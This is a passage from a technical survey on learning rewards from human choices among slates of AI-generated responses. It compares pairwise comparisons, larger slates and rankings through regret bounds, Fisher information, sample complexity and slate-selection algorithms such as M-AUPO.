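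Kang's result is consistent with the four-response example of Zhu and colleagues, in which a greedy policy kept failing however much data arrived. In that example, labelers compared responses 2 and 3 only once, whereas in Kang's setting every response that the reference policy can give keeps appearing on new slates, so the evidence about each one grows.

### Learning while collecting choices

Online, the developer refits the reward after every choice and samples the next slate from the updated policy. The chance of a wrong best response still falls exponentially with each round. The terms of such a series have a finite sum, so the total regret never exceeds

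$$\Delta_{\max}\left(1+\left\lceil\frac{\log(2N)}{c}\right\rceil+\frac{1}{e^{c}-1}\right)$$

however long the process runs. For pairs, the same limit applies to DPO with new comparisons in every round, provided that the optimisation is exact.

This total counts only the response that the fitted reward ranks first in each round. People still see worse responses because the policy that generates the slates stays random even after it has learned the rewards perfectly.

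The online rate c is smaller than the offline one because an updated policy may seldom generate the responses that would expose a mistake. Let η stand for 1/β. The policy generates every response at least exp(−2ηB) times as often as the reference policy does. The proof applies this factor once for each response on the slate, which multiplies the loss gap g by exp(−2ηBK). With η = B = 1, this multiplier is about 0.018 for slates of two and 0.0000001 for slates of eight. Since c depends on g², it shrinks by the square of the multiplier, about 0.0003 for K = 2 and 10⁻¹⁴ for K = 8.

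### Weaker guarantees for longer slates

Taken literally, these bounds favour pairs, but both are upper limits on the error, and g also changes with K, because a longer slate gives a wrong reward more chances to mispredict. With B = 1 and the same g, the log K term in the offline bound means that slates of eight need 2.3 times as many choices as slates of two. The difference is vastly larger online.

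In a small enough problem, one can calculate the true rates. Suppose the reference policy gives a good response, with reward 0.5, half the time and a bad one, with reward −0.5, the other half. The developer only has to decide between this reward and its reverse. Suppose also that people treat repeated responses as the logit model assumes, and that η = 1.

| | Slates of two | Slates of eight |
|---|---|---|
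| Loss gap g | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Rate c in the offline bound | 0.000145 | 0.000140 |
| True exponential rate, offline | 0.058 | 0.106 |
| Share of g left online, according to the bound | 14% | 0.03% |
| True share left once the policy has learned the rewards | 79% | 72% |

The offline bound is slightly worse for slates of eight, but the actual chance of naming the wrong response falls almost twice as fast per choice. The online factor is far too pessimistic because the proof treats every response on the slate as if the policy had made it as rare as possible, even though a policy that makes one response rarer has to make another more common.

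### A simulation with six responses

Kang illustrates the theorem with pairs only, using an artificial problem from *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. Each prompt and each of the six possible responses is a list of five numbers. A table of 25 weights determines the reward for every combination of prompt and response, and a simulated chooser follows the Bradley-Terry model. Kang generated random problems until the best response led by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts. The 47th problem qualified, with a smallest lead of 0.27 and an average lead of 1.9.

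In the online test, Kang ran 50 trials at each of three penalty strengths. Regret fell almost to zero well before round 100, and the running total levelled off. In the offline test, Kang generated 200 datasets and fitted two curves to the average regret between 100 and 1,000 comparisons. On a logarithmic scale, exponential decay had an R² of 0.875, compared with 0.656 for decay proportional to 1/n.

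The exponential curve falls tenfold about every 480 comparisons, but it starts very low, at about 0.0001 after 100 comparisons. Since each mistake loses at least 0.27, the fitted reward was by then wrong on at most about 0.04% of prompts. The two curves differ over a range where the developer already knows the best response to nearly every prompt. The problem is easy because there are only six responses and the leads are so large.

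### How much the margin condition excludes

Kang points out that the simulation violates the margin condition. The fitted weights can take any value from 0 to 1, and the six responses tie if all the weights are 0.

Most reward models violate the margin condition for a similar reason. Suppose a reward model has a single weight for jokes, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Positive weights favour the response with a joke and negative weights favour the one without, so the two responses tie at 0. When the margin condition holds, nearby rewards share a best response. If, in addition, the developer can gradually change any reward in the class into any other without leaving the class, all the rewards share the same best responses, and the developer knows these before collecting any data.

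Under this condition, there is therefore something to learn only if the class consists of separate pieces, such as joke weights below −0.1 and above 0.1. The weights of linear models and neural networks normally vary continuously, so Kang's description of the premises as "minor realistic regularity conditions" understates how restrictive they are.

Part of the result holds even if we require the best response to lead by Δ only under the true reward. Any fitted reward within Δ/2 of the true reward then has the same best response, and the rest of the argument still holds. This explains why regret in the simulation fell as predicted. But the rate now depends on the true reward, and no single rate covers the whole class, because the true lead could be tiny.

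With two responses, reducing the chance of ranking them in the wrong order to 1% takes about 2,200 direct comparisons if the lead is 0.1, and about 220,000 if it is 0.01. A mistake matters less when the lead is small, but for any given number of comparisons n, the expected regret at the least favourable lead is about 0.34/√n, which falls more slowly than the 1/n rate for the regularised policy. Finding the best response is therefore easier than learning the regularised policy only when the best response has a clear lead.

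Clear leads are probably rare in text, since replacing one word with a synonym hardly changes a response's reward. Kang argues that the margin should represent a difference that people would notice. A developer could act on this by setting a tolerance, such as a loss of up to 0.1. If the fitted reward is within 0.05 of the true reward, the loss stays within that tolerance, so the chance of a larger loss falls exponentially without any margin condition.

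### Testing the other premises

Even with compactness, rare responses are a problem. Kang defines the best response over everything the reference policy could generate, and a language model gives almost any text some probability. If the best response has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing as a sample, a mistake about its reward affects only about K slates in a million. The loss gap g is then tiny, so learning the best response requires an enormous number of choices.

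The logit premise is doubtful for K above 2, because samples from the same policy can include near-copies that split the vote. Xu and colleagues showed that the fitted reward can then favour the less popular kind of response. In that case, collecting more choices only increases confidence in the wrong answer.

Kang extends the result beyond the logit model, but only for pairwise comparisons, a finite set of responses and a finite list of M candidate preference functions. Each candidate gives the probability that people prefer one response to another. These probabilities needn't come from rewards, so people could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

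With such a cycle, "best" needs a new definition. Kang uses a game in which two policies each try to produce the preferred response, and each pays the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy. The game has a single equilibrium, and a response's score is its average chance of beating a response drawn from the equilibrium policy. The chance that the fitted candidate leads to a worse choice than the true one is at most

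$$(M-1)\,e^{-\kappa t},\qquad \kappa=e^{-2\eta}\,h$$

after t rounds, where h measures how easily comparisons under the reference policy distinguish the most similar pair of candidates that disagree in a costly way.

The best response in this sense depends on the reference policy. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and the reference policy gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each. With a heavy penalty, the equilibrium stays close to the reference policy, and C scores highest, at about 0.55, because it beats A, the most common response. If B were the most common response, A would score highest.

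### Choosing an acceptable response

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, assume that every response is either good or bad, and use no model of choice. The learner sees which responses on each training slate are good. This is the acceptable-set feedback described at the start, without labelling errors. It suits tasks such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. Given a new prompt and K samples from the reference policy, the learner must pick a good one with probability at least 1 − ε.

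No learner can succeed if the slate contains nothing good. Hanneke and colleagues therefore assume that the reference policy gives a good response to every prompt with probability at least γ. The chance that all K samples are bad is then at most (1 − γ)^K, and this is below ε if

$$K\ge\frac1\gamma\log\frac1\varepsilon$$

For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this gives 10 × log 20, or about 30 responses. The learner can still pick a bad response from a slate that contains a good one, so the full theorem allows half of ε for each kind of failure. That replaces log(1/ε) with log(2/ε) and raises the slate size to 37.

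Whether a finite amount of training data is enough depends on the class of possible rewards. Take a prompt with four possible recipes and a class of four rewards:

| Candidate reward | Chilli | Soup | Curry | Pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| 2 | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| 3 | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| 4 | Bad | Good | Bad | Good |

The class contains every combination of a winner from chilli and soup with a winner from curry and pie, so finding out which of the first two is good reveals nothing about the other two. In learning theory terms, the class shatters these two pairs. The alignment dimension is the largest number of pairs that a class can shatter. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, but different pairs may belong to different prompts. Here the dimension is 2, because shattering three pairs would require at least eight rewards. Shattered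 pairs from the same prompt can't overlap, because shattering chilli–soup together with soup–curry would require a reward that makes the soup both good and bad.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible exactly when the alignment dimension is finite. If it is infinite, then for any number m of training slates, an adversary can find a shattered set of at least 4mK² pairs and toss a coin to decide the winner of each. The training data reveal at most mK of the winners. With probability at least 3/4, a new slate contains only responses from pairs the learner hasn't seen, in which case the learner picks badly half the time. So the learner's average error is at least 3/8, whatever method it uses.

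If the dimension is finite, the learner can train a comparator that predicts which of two responses is good when exactly one of them is. It then runs a tournament on the new slate and picks the response with the most wins. Suppose three of eight responses are good and the comparator judges every mixed pair correctly. Each good response wins at least five times because it beats all the bad ones, and a bad response can beat only the other four bad ones, so the winner must be good.

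The comparator has to be very accurate, because a slate of 37 contains 666 pairs. For ε = 0.05, the proof allows a mistake on about one random pair in 27,000. The amount of training data needed grows roughly in proportion to K²/ε times the alignment dimension. Training uses two randomly chosen responses from each slate and ignores the labels of the rest, so a person or program preparing the data would have to judge only two responses per prompt, even though the learner later chooses from 37.

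Choosing a good response can be much easier than learning the reward. Suppose each of infinitely many prompts has two possible responses, the first always good and the second good or bad with no pattern. Nobody can predict the second response's label on a new prompt, but a learner can pick the first response whenever it appears and otherwise pick the second, which must then be good because the slate is assumed to contain a good response. The alignment dimension is 0. A learner that fits any reward consistent with its data might wrongly predict that the second response is good on every new prompt, and pick it.

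Pessimism can help or fail in such problems. Suppose the responses are recipes ordered by spiciness, and each prompt has an unknown spiciness limit above which recipes are bad. The cautious choice, the mildest recipe on the slate, is good if any recipe on the slate is good. But suppose instead that the first response is good on every prompt except one unknown prompt, where it may be bad and the second response is good. On a new prompt, no response is good under every reward that fits the data, so a pessimistic learner rejects both. The tournament method still works, because the alignment dimension is only 1.

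This theorem doesn't extend to single choices, because they don't show whether the chosen response is good. The theory also doesn't allow for a labeler who makes mistakes. Hanneke and colleagues leave real-valued rewards and preferences between two responses as an open problem.

### Predicting choices from every slate

Some developers need accurate choice probabilities, not just a winner. Chierichetti and colleagues study this goal in *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time*. There are n fixed items, each with its own weight, and the learner can sample a choice from any slate any number of times. It must predict the choice probabilities for every possible slate (more than a million when n = 20), with a total error of at most ε on each.

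A model that predicts choices from the full set accurately can still be far off on a smaller slate. Suppose three items have choice probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, and a fitted model predicts 90%, 7.5% and 2.5%. No prediction is off by more than 2.5 percentage points. But on a slate with only the last two items, the model predicts that the second item is chosen 75% of the time, when the true rate is 50%.

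Small errors in pairwise probabilities can also lead to large errors on bigger slates. Suppose one item has a weight of 100 and a hundred others each have a weight of 1. The heavy item wins 99% of its pairwise comparisons. If the learner estimates 99.5%, the implied weight is 199. On a slate of all 101 items, the heavy item wins 50% of the time, but the fitted model predicts 67%.

To solve this, the algorithm measures ratios of weights where they matter. It sorts the items roughly by weight, groups those with similar weights, and compares each item with one representative of its group. It then compares some of the representatives with one another and multiplies ratios along short chains of comparisons, so that errors don't accumulate. When one item is so heavy that all the lighter ones together would almost never win against it, the algorithm doesn't measure the exact ratio.

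| How the learner chooses slates | Choices that are enough | Choices that any method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptively, using earlier answers | n log n / ε² | n log n / ε² |
| All in advance | (n² / ε³) log n log(n/ε) | n² log n / ε² |

The table leaves out constant factors. Without them, 1,000 items and an error of 0.1 take about 700,000 adaptive choices, or at least 700 million if the learner has to fix every slate beforehand. The adaptive learner needs fewer because it can work out which items have similar weights and concentrate on those, instead of covering every pair that might turn out to be close. (The published conference version of *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* had ε³ in the adaptive algorithm's bound, and the newer full version closes the gap.)

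A stricter goal also requires the predicted probabilities to be accurate in relative terms, except for items that rarely win. For this goal, the adaptive learner needs on the order of n log n / ε³ choices, and no method can improve on that rate either.

These results suit a fixed set of items, such as 100 language models on a leaderboard. They don't apply directly to a reward model, which relies on shared parameters to score new responses to new prompts.

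All of these algorithms show only pairs, but Chierichetti and colleagues prove the lower limits for slates of any size, so longer slates can't reduce the number of choices by more than a constant factor in the adaptive case. The proof uses an extreme case in which items come in closely matched pairs and each pair is vastly heavier than the one before. On a longer slate, an item from the heaviest pair almost always wins, so the choice gives no information about the others. Several answers sampled from the same language model are usually much closer in quality. A constant factor of two or three would also still matter to a developer who pays for every choice.

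## How much information a larger slate gives

Under the multinomial logit model, a person's choice of one response from a slate of nine gives a developer less than twice as much information about the rewards as a choice between two, even though the person passes over eight responses instead of one. A full ranking of the nine gives about twelve times as much information as a choice between two.

### Entropy and Fisher information

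The entropy of a choice measures how unpredictable it is, in bits:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is highest, at log₂ K bits, when all K responses are equally likely. The maximum is 1 bit for a slate of two, 2 for four and 3 for eight. A choice from the dinner slate has an entropy of 1.72 bits, and a choice between the chilli and the soup has 0.96.

Unpredictable choices aren't always informative. A labeler who clicks at random on slates of four produces the full 2 bits of entropy each time but reveals nothing about the rewards. Fisher information is the relevant measure for fitting a reward model. If each choice carries twice as much Fisher information, the developer needs half as many choices for the same standard error.

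For a linear reward, as before, it is the covariance matrix of the features under the choice probabilities. A variance is also half the average squared difference between two independent draws, so we can write the same matrix as a sum over pairs of responses:

$$I=\sum_{j}p_j(\phi_j-\bar\phi)(\phi_j-\bar\phi)^{\top}=\sum_{i<j}p_i\,p_j\,(\phi_i-\phi_j)(\phi_i-\phi_j)^{\top}$$

Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, use this form to study rankings. A pair of responses adds a lot of information only if people are reasonably likely to choose either one and the two have different features.

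Near-copies therefore add almost no information. Suppose A and B are equally good and differ by 1 in a single feature. A choice between them carries 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of a unit of information about that feature's weight. If the developer adds two copies of A, the logit model gives each of the four responses a 1/4 chance of being chosen. Three pairs contain B and a version of A, and each contributes 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The total is 3/16, so the longer slate is less informative even if people treat copies as the model assumes.

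### Equally good responses

Now suppose that all K responses have the same reward and that their features are independent draws from one distribution with covariance matrix V. Every product p_i p_j is 1/K², there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and the outer product of the feature differences averages 2V. The expected information in a single choice is therefore

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{K^2}\cdot 2V=\frac{K-1}{K}\,V$$

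With V as the unit, a pair gives 1/2, a slate of four gives 3/4, and no slate gives more than 1.

The limit comes from the gradient of a choice's log-likelihood with respect to the weights, which is the chosen response's features minus the slate's average features. On a slate of two, the chosen response makes up half of that average, which cancels half of the variance. On a long slate, the average hardly varies, so the gradient has nearly the full variance of one response's features, which is the most it can have.

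A ranking is a chain of choices from slates of K, K − 1 and so on down to 2. When the rewards are equal, the early picks don't favour any features, so the remaining responses are still like independent draws. Adding up the steps gives

$$\sum_{j=2}^{K}\frac{j-1}{j}=K-\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K\right)$$

The table expresses these amounts as the number of separate comparisons between two equally good responses that would give the same information.

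| Responses on the slate | Single choice | Top two | Full ranking | Pairs in the full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 6 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 12.3 | 36 |

To get as much information as 1,500 pairwise comparisons give, a developer would need 1,000 single choices from slates of four responses or about 840 from slates of nine. About 390 rankings of four responses or 120 rankings of nine would also be enough.

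A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but they all come from nine noisy impressions. If the developer could observe the labeler's nine totals of reward plus error directly, each would give one unit of information, because the standard Gumbel distribution has a Fisher information of 1. Those nine units are as much information as 18 pairwise comparisons give, and the ranking gives about two-thirds of that amount.

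Hajek and colleagues prove a corresponding limit for estimating the rewards of a fixed set of items. When all rewards are equal, the information per item shown is 1/4 of a unit for pairs and approaches 1 for very long rankings. They checked this in a simulation by cutting full rankings of 1,024 items into slates of 2 to 512 items, which kept the total number of items shown constant. Going from very long slates to pairs raised the squared error about fourfold when all rewards were equal and about sixfold when rewards ranged from −2 to 2.

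For single choices, by contrast, the information per response shown falls as the slate grows, from 0.25 units on a slate of two to 0.19 on a slate of four and 0.10 on a slate of nine.

### A clear favourite

Rewards are rarely all equal, and a favourite makes the choice more predictable. Suppose a developer wants to learn the weight of a further feature, such as metric units, that turns up at random in the responses and has little effect on choices. Each pair again contributes 2p_i p_j units, and these add up to

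$$2\sum_{i<j}p_i\,p_j=1-\sum_{i}p_i^2$$

This is the probability that two people choosing independently would pick different responses. The next table gives the information in these units, with the original dinner slate in the third row. In the last row, the chilli's reward is 4 instead of 1.

| Slate | Chance of picking the favourite | Single choice | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good responses | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
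| Four equally good responses | 25% | 0.75 | 1.92 |
| Dinner slate | 47% | 0.66 | 1.56 |
| Dinner slate with a much better chilli | 95% | 0.10 | 1.02 |

When the chilli is much better than the other three responses, a choice from the four gives a fifth as much information as a choice between two evenly matched responses. A ranking is still useful because the person also has to compare the other three. Including a response that hardly anyone would pick also adds little information. Removing the remarks on prices from the original dinner slate would lower the information from a single choice from 0.66 units to 0.61.

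If logit noise caused all the disagreement among the OpenAI researchers, who agreed on about 60% of their slates of four, a typical choice carried about 0.4 units, which is less than an evenly matched pair gives. (Pairs from those slates would often have been uneven as well.)

### Searching for the best item

Precise rewards aren't always the goal. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, ask how many rounds a learner needs to find a near-best item among n. In each round the learner shows K items of its choice and sees which one wins. With probability at least 1 − δ, it has to name an item that would win more than ½ − ε of its direct comparisons with the best item. They prove that, in the worst case, single choices require a number of rounds on the order of

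$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta$$

whatever the slate size. For 100 items and ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 120,000 before constant factors.

The proof compares a baseline world with n − 1 alternatives. In the baseline, item 1 beats every other item with odds of R = (½ + ε)/(½ − ε), and the other items are equally good. For ε = 0.05, R is about 1.22. In each alternative, the weight of a different one of these other items, a, is multiplied by R², so that a beats item 1 with odds of R. A reliable learner must nearly always answer "item 1" in the baseline and "item a" in the alternative, so it must collect enough evidence to distinguish them.

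The KL divergence between the choice probabilities in the two worlds measures the evidence from one round. A standard result on sequential testing requires the expected total over all rounds to be at least log(1/(2.4δ)) for each alternative, or about 2.1 for δ = 0.05. A slate without item a provides no evidence about that alternative. If a is on the slate and item 1 isn't, the evidence from one round is at most

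$$\frac{K-1}{K^2}\left(R-\frac1R\right)^2$$

The evidence a slate gives about any one alternative shrinks as the slate grows, because item a wins only about one round in K in the baseline, so changing its weight has a small effect on the choice probabilities. But a slate of K items gives evidence about K alternatives at once, so its total evidence is at most (K − 1)/K times (R − 1/R)². Slates that include item 1 also provide at most (R − 1/R)², which is proportional to ε² for small ε. The learner needs total evidence proportional to (n − 1) log(1/δ), and dividing this by the maximum evidence per slate gives the bound.

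The factor (K − 1)/K also appears in the Fisher information for equally good responses. Saha and Gopalan round it up to 1, which doesn't matter for a result about orders of magnitude. A result that holds "whatever the slate size" in this sense is therefore consistent with slates of nine needing only 56% as many rounds as pairs.

They explain the result as two effects that cancel. A larger slate tests more items per round, but a good item is less likely to win against K − 1 others. They also explain it more roughly by saying that one choice provides only about log K bits, which isn't much more than a pair provides. Entropy gives the wrong growth rate here, since a choice from 1,024 items can have ten times the entropy of a choice from two but always has less than twice the Fisher information.

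An algorithm in the same paper achieves the optimal order if the learner may show slates of any size up to K. If every slate must contain exactly K items, the best guarantee has log(K/δ) in place of log(1/δ). Saha and Gopalan conjecture that the extra log K is unavoidable unless δ is small. If they are right, requiring very long slates would slow the search when δ is not small.

Top-m rankings lower the bound by a factor of m. The evidence in a ranking is the sum of the evidence in its successive choices, and each further place adds at most about as much as the first. The paper's algorithms achieve this reduction up to logarithmic factors. The reduction is smaller when m is close to K, because the later choices are among few responses and the last place is already determined. When rewards are equal, ranking the top two of nine responses gives 1.98 times as much Fisher information as picking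 the best, but ranking all nine gives only 6.9 times as much.

Ranking all n items takes more rounds than finding a good one, but the number of rounds depends on the slate in the same way. In *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, Saha and Gopalan (2018) allow the learner to misorder two items only if their weights differ by less than ε. With single choices, the learner then needs on the order of (n/ε²) log(n/δ) rounds for any slate size, and top-m rankings again divide this by m. For 100 items and δ = 0.05, the larger logarithm means that ranking them all takes about 2.5 times as many rounds as finding a near-best one.

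### When a longer slate speeds up the search

These are worst-case results, and the worst case has many items that are almost as good as the best. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* gives bounds that depend on the actual weights. Set the best item's weight to 1 and let θ_i be the weight of item i. To find the best item with probability above 1 − δ from single choices, any method needs a number of rounds on the order of at least

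$$\max\left(\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{\theta_i}{(1-\theta_i)^2},\;\frac nK\right)\log\frac1\delta$$

The sum is the number of observations needed to separate the best item from items that are nearly as good, and slate size doesn't affect it. The second term is the number needed to show every item at least a few times, and a longer slate reduces this term.

Suppose there are 100 items, and ignore constants and the factor log(1/δ). If the 99 items other than the best each have a weight of 0.99, the sum is about 980,000, and the second term, for showing every item, is negligible by comparison. If they each have a weight of 0.01, the sum is about 1, while the second term is 50 for pairs and 11 for slates of nine, so long slates can eliminate most of the queries.

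The paper's algorithm exploits such easy cases. Its guarantee depends on the average weight of the K best items, which for slates of nine is 0.99 in the hard example and 0.12 in the easy one. In simulations with slates of five, doubling the number of ranked places roughly halved the number of rounds.

A clear favourite therefore makes the best response easier to identify but accurate rewards harder to estimate. A few wins are enough to show that the favourite is best, so a long slate lets the learner dismiss many rivals quickly. But those wins give little information about how the rivals compare with one another or exactly how far ahead the favourite is.

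### Choice models other than the logit

In *Choice Bandits*, the regret of a slate is the sum, over its options, of how much less likely people are to pick each option than the best one. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, total regret over T rounds must grow at least in proportion to n log T. K does not appear in this bound either.

A logit example in which the best option has a weight of 1.1 and all the others have a weight of 1 suggests why. The regret is 0.048 for a pair that includes the best option and 0.078 for a slate of five that includes it, which is 1.65 times as much. The Fisher information in the choice rises by a factor of about 1.6, so the added regret offsets nearly all the extra information.

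Agarwal and colleagues ran their algorithm on eight datasets, comparing slates of up to two options with slates of up to five. They report lower regret with the larger limit on two artificial choice models, a dataset of sushi preferences and votes from an election in Dublin. They don't report this improvement for either of their two logit datasets.

In one of the artificial models, the best option always gets 51% of the choices and the others on the slate share the remaining 49% equally. The best option is hard to identify in a pair, where it wins 51 to 49. On a slate of five, each other option gets only about 12%, so the best one is easy to identify. This model violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives in a way that favours long slates.

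*Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) keeps independent, identically distributed errors but replaces the Gumbel distribution with others, including the normal and exponential. Its central quantity is the smallest ratio of a better item's chance of winning to a worse item's, over all slates of a given size that contain both. Under the logit model, this ratio is the same on every such slate. Under the other distributions it varies, but it always exceeds 1 by at least a constant times the reward gap.

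An algorithm that splits choices into pairs finds a near-best item in on the order of (n/ε²) log(K/δ) rounds. If each round returns a top-m ranking, the number of rounds falls by a factor of m. The matching lower bound uses logit examples, so it doesn't show that larger slates are equally unhelpful under other kinds of noise.

We can check by repeating the Fisher information calculation. Let the noise have density f and cumulative distribution F, and let all K responses be equally good. If one response's reward rises by a small amount h, each rival's chance of winning falls by ah, where

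$$a=\int f(x)^2\,F(x)^{K-2}\,dx$$

This integral measures how often two given responses nearly tie for first place. The response's own chance rises by (K − 1)ah. Dividing these changes by the original probability, 1/K, gives the derivatives of the log-likelihood, and the expected information in a single choice comes to

$$K^3(K-1)\,a^2\,V$$

For Gumbel noise, a is 1/K², which gives (K − 1)/K as before. The table shows the information as a multiple of that from a pair under the same noise.

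| Responses on the slate | Gumbel noise (logit) | Normal noise (probit) | Exponential noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 0.56 |

On a long slate, the winner usually has an unusually large positive error, so the right tail of the noise matters most. A normal tail thins out at an increasing rate, so a small lead in reward helps a response more when the winning total is higher, and the information keeps growing roughly in proportion to log K, where K is the number of responses on the slate. Exponential and Gumbel tails thin out at a constant rate, so a small lead doesn't become more helpful on very long slates. With exponential noise, a choice from nine responses is less informative than a choice from two.

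The limit of twice the information from a pairwise comparison therefore follows from Gumbel noise and doesn't hold for every model of choice. Probit and Bradley-Terry fit pairs about equally well, so a developer with only pairwise comparisons can't easily tell whether a choice from nine responses would give as much information as 1.8 of those comparisons or 3.9.

### Noise that grows with the slate

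Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, study how accurately the rewards of a fixed set of d items can be estimated from choices that each pick one item from a slate of K. Their theorem covers a broad class of choice models that includes the logit. With n choices spread evenly over the possible slates, the smallest achievable squared error, summed over the items, is proportional to d²/n, and the slate size K affects only the constant factors. Twice as many items therefore need four times as many choices for the same total error.

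The constants in the bounds are too loose to compare slates of two with slates of four. The upper bound has a factor of K² and the lower bound has a factor of 1/K², and several other terms also depend on K. Shah and colleagues, like Zhu and colleagues, consider only small slates because people struggle to compare many items. They caution that understanding the tradeoffs in choosing a slate size requires "a more refined modeling and analysis".

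One reason they give is that people choose more noisily from longer slates, so the choice probabilities depend on K. In the logit model, this would mean a higher temperature. When the responses are equally good, the information about rewards is inversely proportional to the square of the temperature, so a small increase in temperature is enough to cancel the advantage of a longer slate.

| Feedback | Information relative to a pair, at the same temperature | Increase in temperature that cancels the gain |
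|---|---|---|
| Single choice from four | 1.5 | 22% |
| Single choice from nine | 1.8 | 33% |
| Full ranking of four | 3.8 | 96% |
| Full ranking of nine | 12.3 | 251% |

When labelers make a single choice from each slate, a modest increase in noise can cancel the benefit of a larger slate. A labeler who skims nine responses could easily be a third noisier than one who reads two carefully, and the seven extra responses would then add nothing to the precision of the reward estimates. With rankings, it would take much more noise to cancel the benefit, although people may also be least careful when ranking the middle of a long slate.

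### Getting a good response onto the slate

A longer slate is also more likely to contain a good response, an advantage that none of these measures of precision reflects. If good responses are rare, a slate of two usually contains none, so labelers can't choose one. Suppose again that the reference policy writes a good response 10% of the time. A slate of K then contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.9^K.

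The labeler still has to pick a good response. The last column of the table assumes that good responses all have a reward 2 higher than ordinary responses, so a good one wins 88% of direct comparisons with an ordinary one.

| Responses on the slate | Slate contains a good response | Person picks a good response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 17% |
| 4 | 34% | 25% |
| 9 | 61% | 35% |

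Going from two responses to nine more than triples the chance that a good response is on the slate and doubles the chance that the person picks one. The chance of picking a good response never exceeds 45%, however long the slate gets, because of the competition that Saha and Gopalan describe. A longer slate has more good responses, but also more ordinary ones that might win by luck.

How much this advantage matters depends on what the developer does with the choice. A slate that contains a good response is valuable if users receive the response they pick, or if the developer trains the policy to imitate the winners, even when the choice adds little precision to the reward model. A developer who only wants to know how much people care about features that already vary widely among ordinary responses doesn't need good responses on the slate.

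## Deciding how many responses to show, and which

One slate can give much more information than another of the same length, because a pair of responses contributes little unless the two differ and a labeler could prefer either one. Developers usually show labelers random samples from one policy. They could instead generate more responses than labelers have time to read, and choose which ones to show.

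The choice of which items to compare matters even when the list of items is fixed, such as 20 language models on a leaderboard. When comparisons cover all pairs of d items evenly, the total squared error after n comparisons is proportional to d²/n. Shah and colleagues prove that if the items are arranged in a line and each is compared only with its neighbours, the worst-case error is at least proportional to d³/n. Comparing every item with one central item does about as well as comparing all pairs.

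### Planning slates in advance

Statisticians call a planned set of slates a design. The most common criterion for choosing one, D-optimality, is to maximise the determinant of the total Fisher information matrix. Suppose some slates give information only about the weight on jokes, and the others only about the weight on metric units. With 100 slates, the determinant is proportional to the product of the two counts, which is 2,500 for an even split and 900 for a split of 90 to 10. The criterion therefore favours designs that cover all the features.

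Economists have long used such designs in surveys. According to *The Dimensionality of a Choice Experiment*, a chapter on survey design, the information in a logit choice depends on the weights the researcher wants to learn. Researchers therefore run a pilot survey to get rough weights, or average the criterion over a range of plausible weights. The chapter also warns that a design optimised for the wrong choice model can be inefficient.

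Two papers apply optimal design to rankings. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) starts with many lists of K items and selects which lists people should rank, to misorder as few pairs as possible across all the lists. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) starts with one long list and selects which K of its items to show together. A list of 100 items has 75 million possible slates of five and 16 billion of seven, so checking them all is impractical. At each step, the paper's algorithm, DopeWolfe, draws a random sample of slates and shifts the design towards the one that would improve it most.

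### How M-AUPO builds a slate

In preference training, prompts usually arrive from users or a dataset, and each has its own candidate responses. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) studies this case, with the reward modelled as linear in known features. In each round, its algorithm, M-AUPO (Maximizing Average Uncertainty for Preference Optimization), receives a random prompt, picks up to K of the N candidates, and learns from a person's ranking of those it picked.

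M-AUPO keeps a matrix H, which adds up the curvature of the loss over all past choices. If earlier slates varied a lot in some feature, H is large in that direction and the uncertainty about that feature's weight is small. In the version that splits rankings into pairs, a slate S has the score

$$f(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j<k}p_{jk}(1-p_{jk})\,(\phi_j-\phi_k)^{\top}H^{-1}(\phi_j-\phi_k)$$

Here p_jk is the fitted probability that response j beats response k, and the last part of the formula is the squared uncertainty about the reward gap between them. A pair therefore adds most to the score when the model can't predict the winner and past slates contained few pairs that differed in a similar way.

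Each round has three steps:

1. M-AUPO finds the pair of candidates with the highest score.
2. It adds the response that gives the highest new score, provided that the score doesn't fall. It repeats this until the slate has K responses or every remaining candidate would lower the score.
3. A person ranks the slate, and M-AUPO updates the weights and H.

In the dinner slate with the much better chilli, the rewards are 4 for the chilli, 0.5 for the soup, 0 for the chicken and −1 for the remarks on prices. Suppose the fitted rewards are correct and the squared uncertainty is 1 for every pair.

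| Slate | Score |
|---|---|
| Soup and chicken | 0.118 |
| Soup, chicken and remarks | 0.194 |
| All four | 0.158 |

M-AUPO shows the first three responses and leaves out the chilli, because under the model the chilli already has at least a 97% chance of beating each of the others. Leaving it out makes sense for learning the weights, but not if the user will receive the response they pick.

The rule is less strict when the fitted rewards are equal. The score is then a quarter of the responses' total squared distance from their average, measured in units of uncertainty. Adding a response never reduces this total, so M-AUPO fills the slate, and it includes near-copies if the candidates offer nothing more distinctive. A developer still has to remove these separately.

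### An error bound that shrinks with slate size

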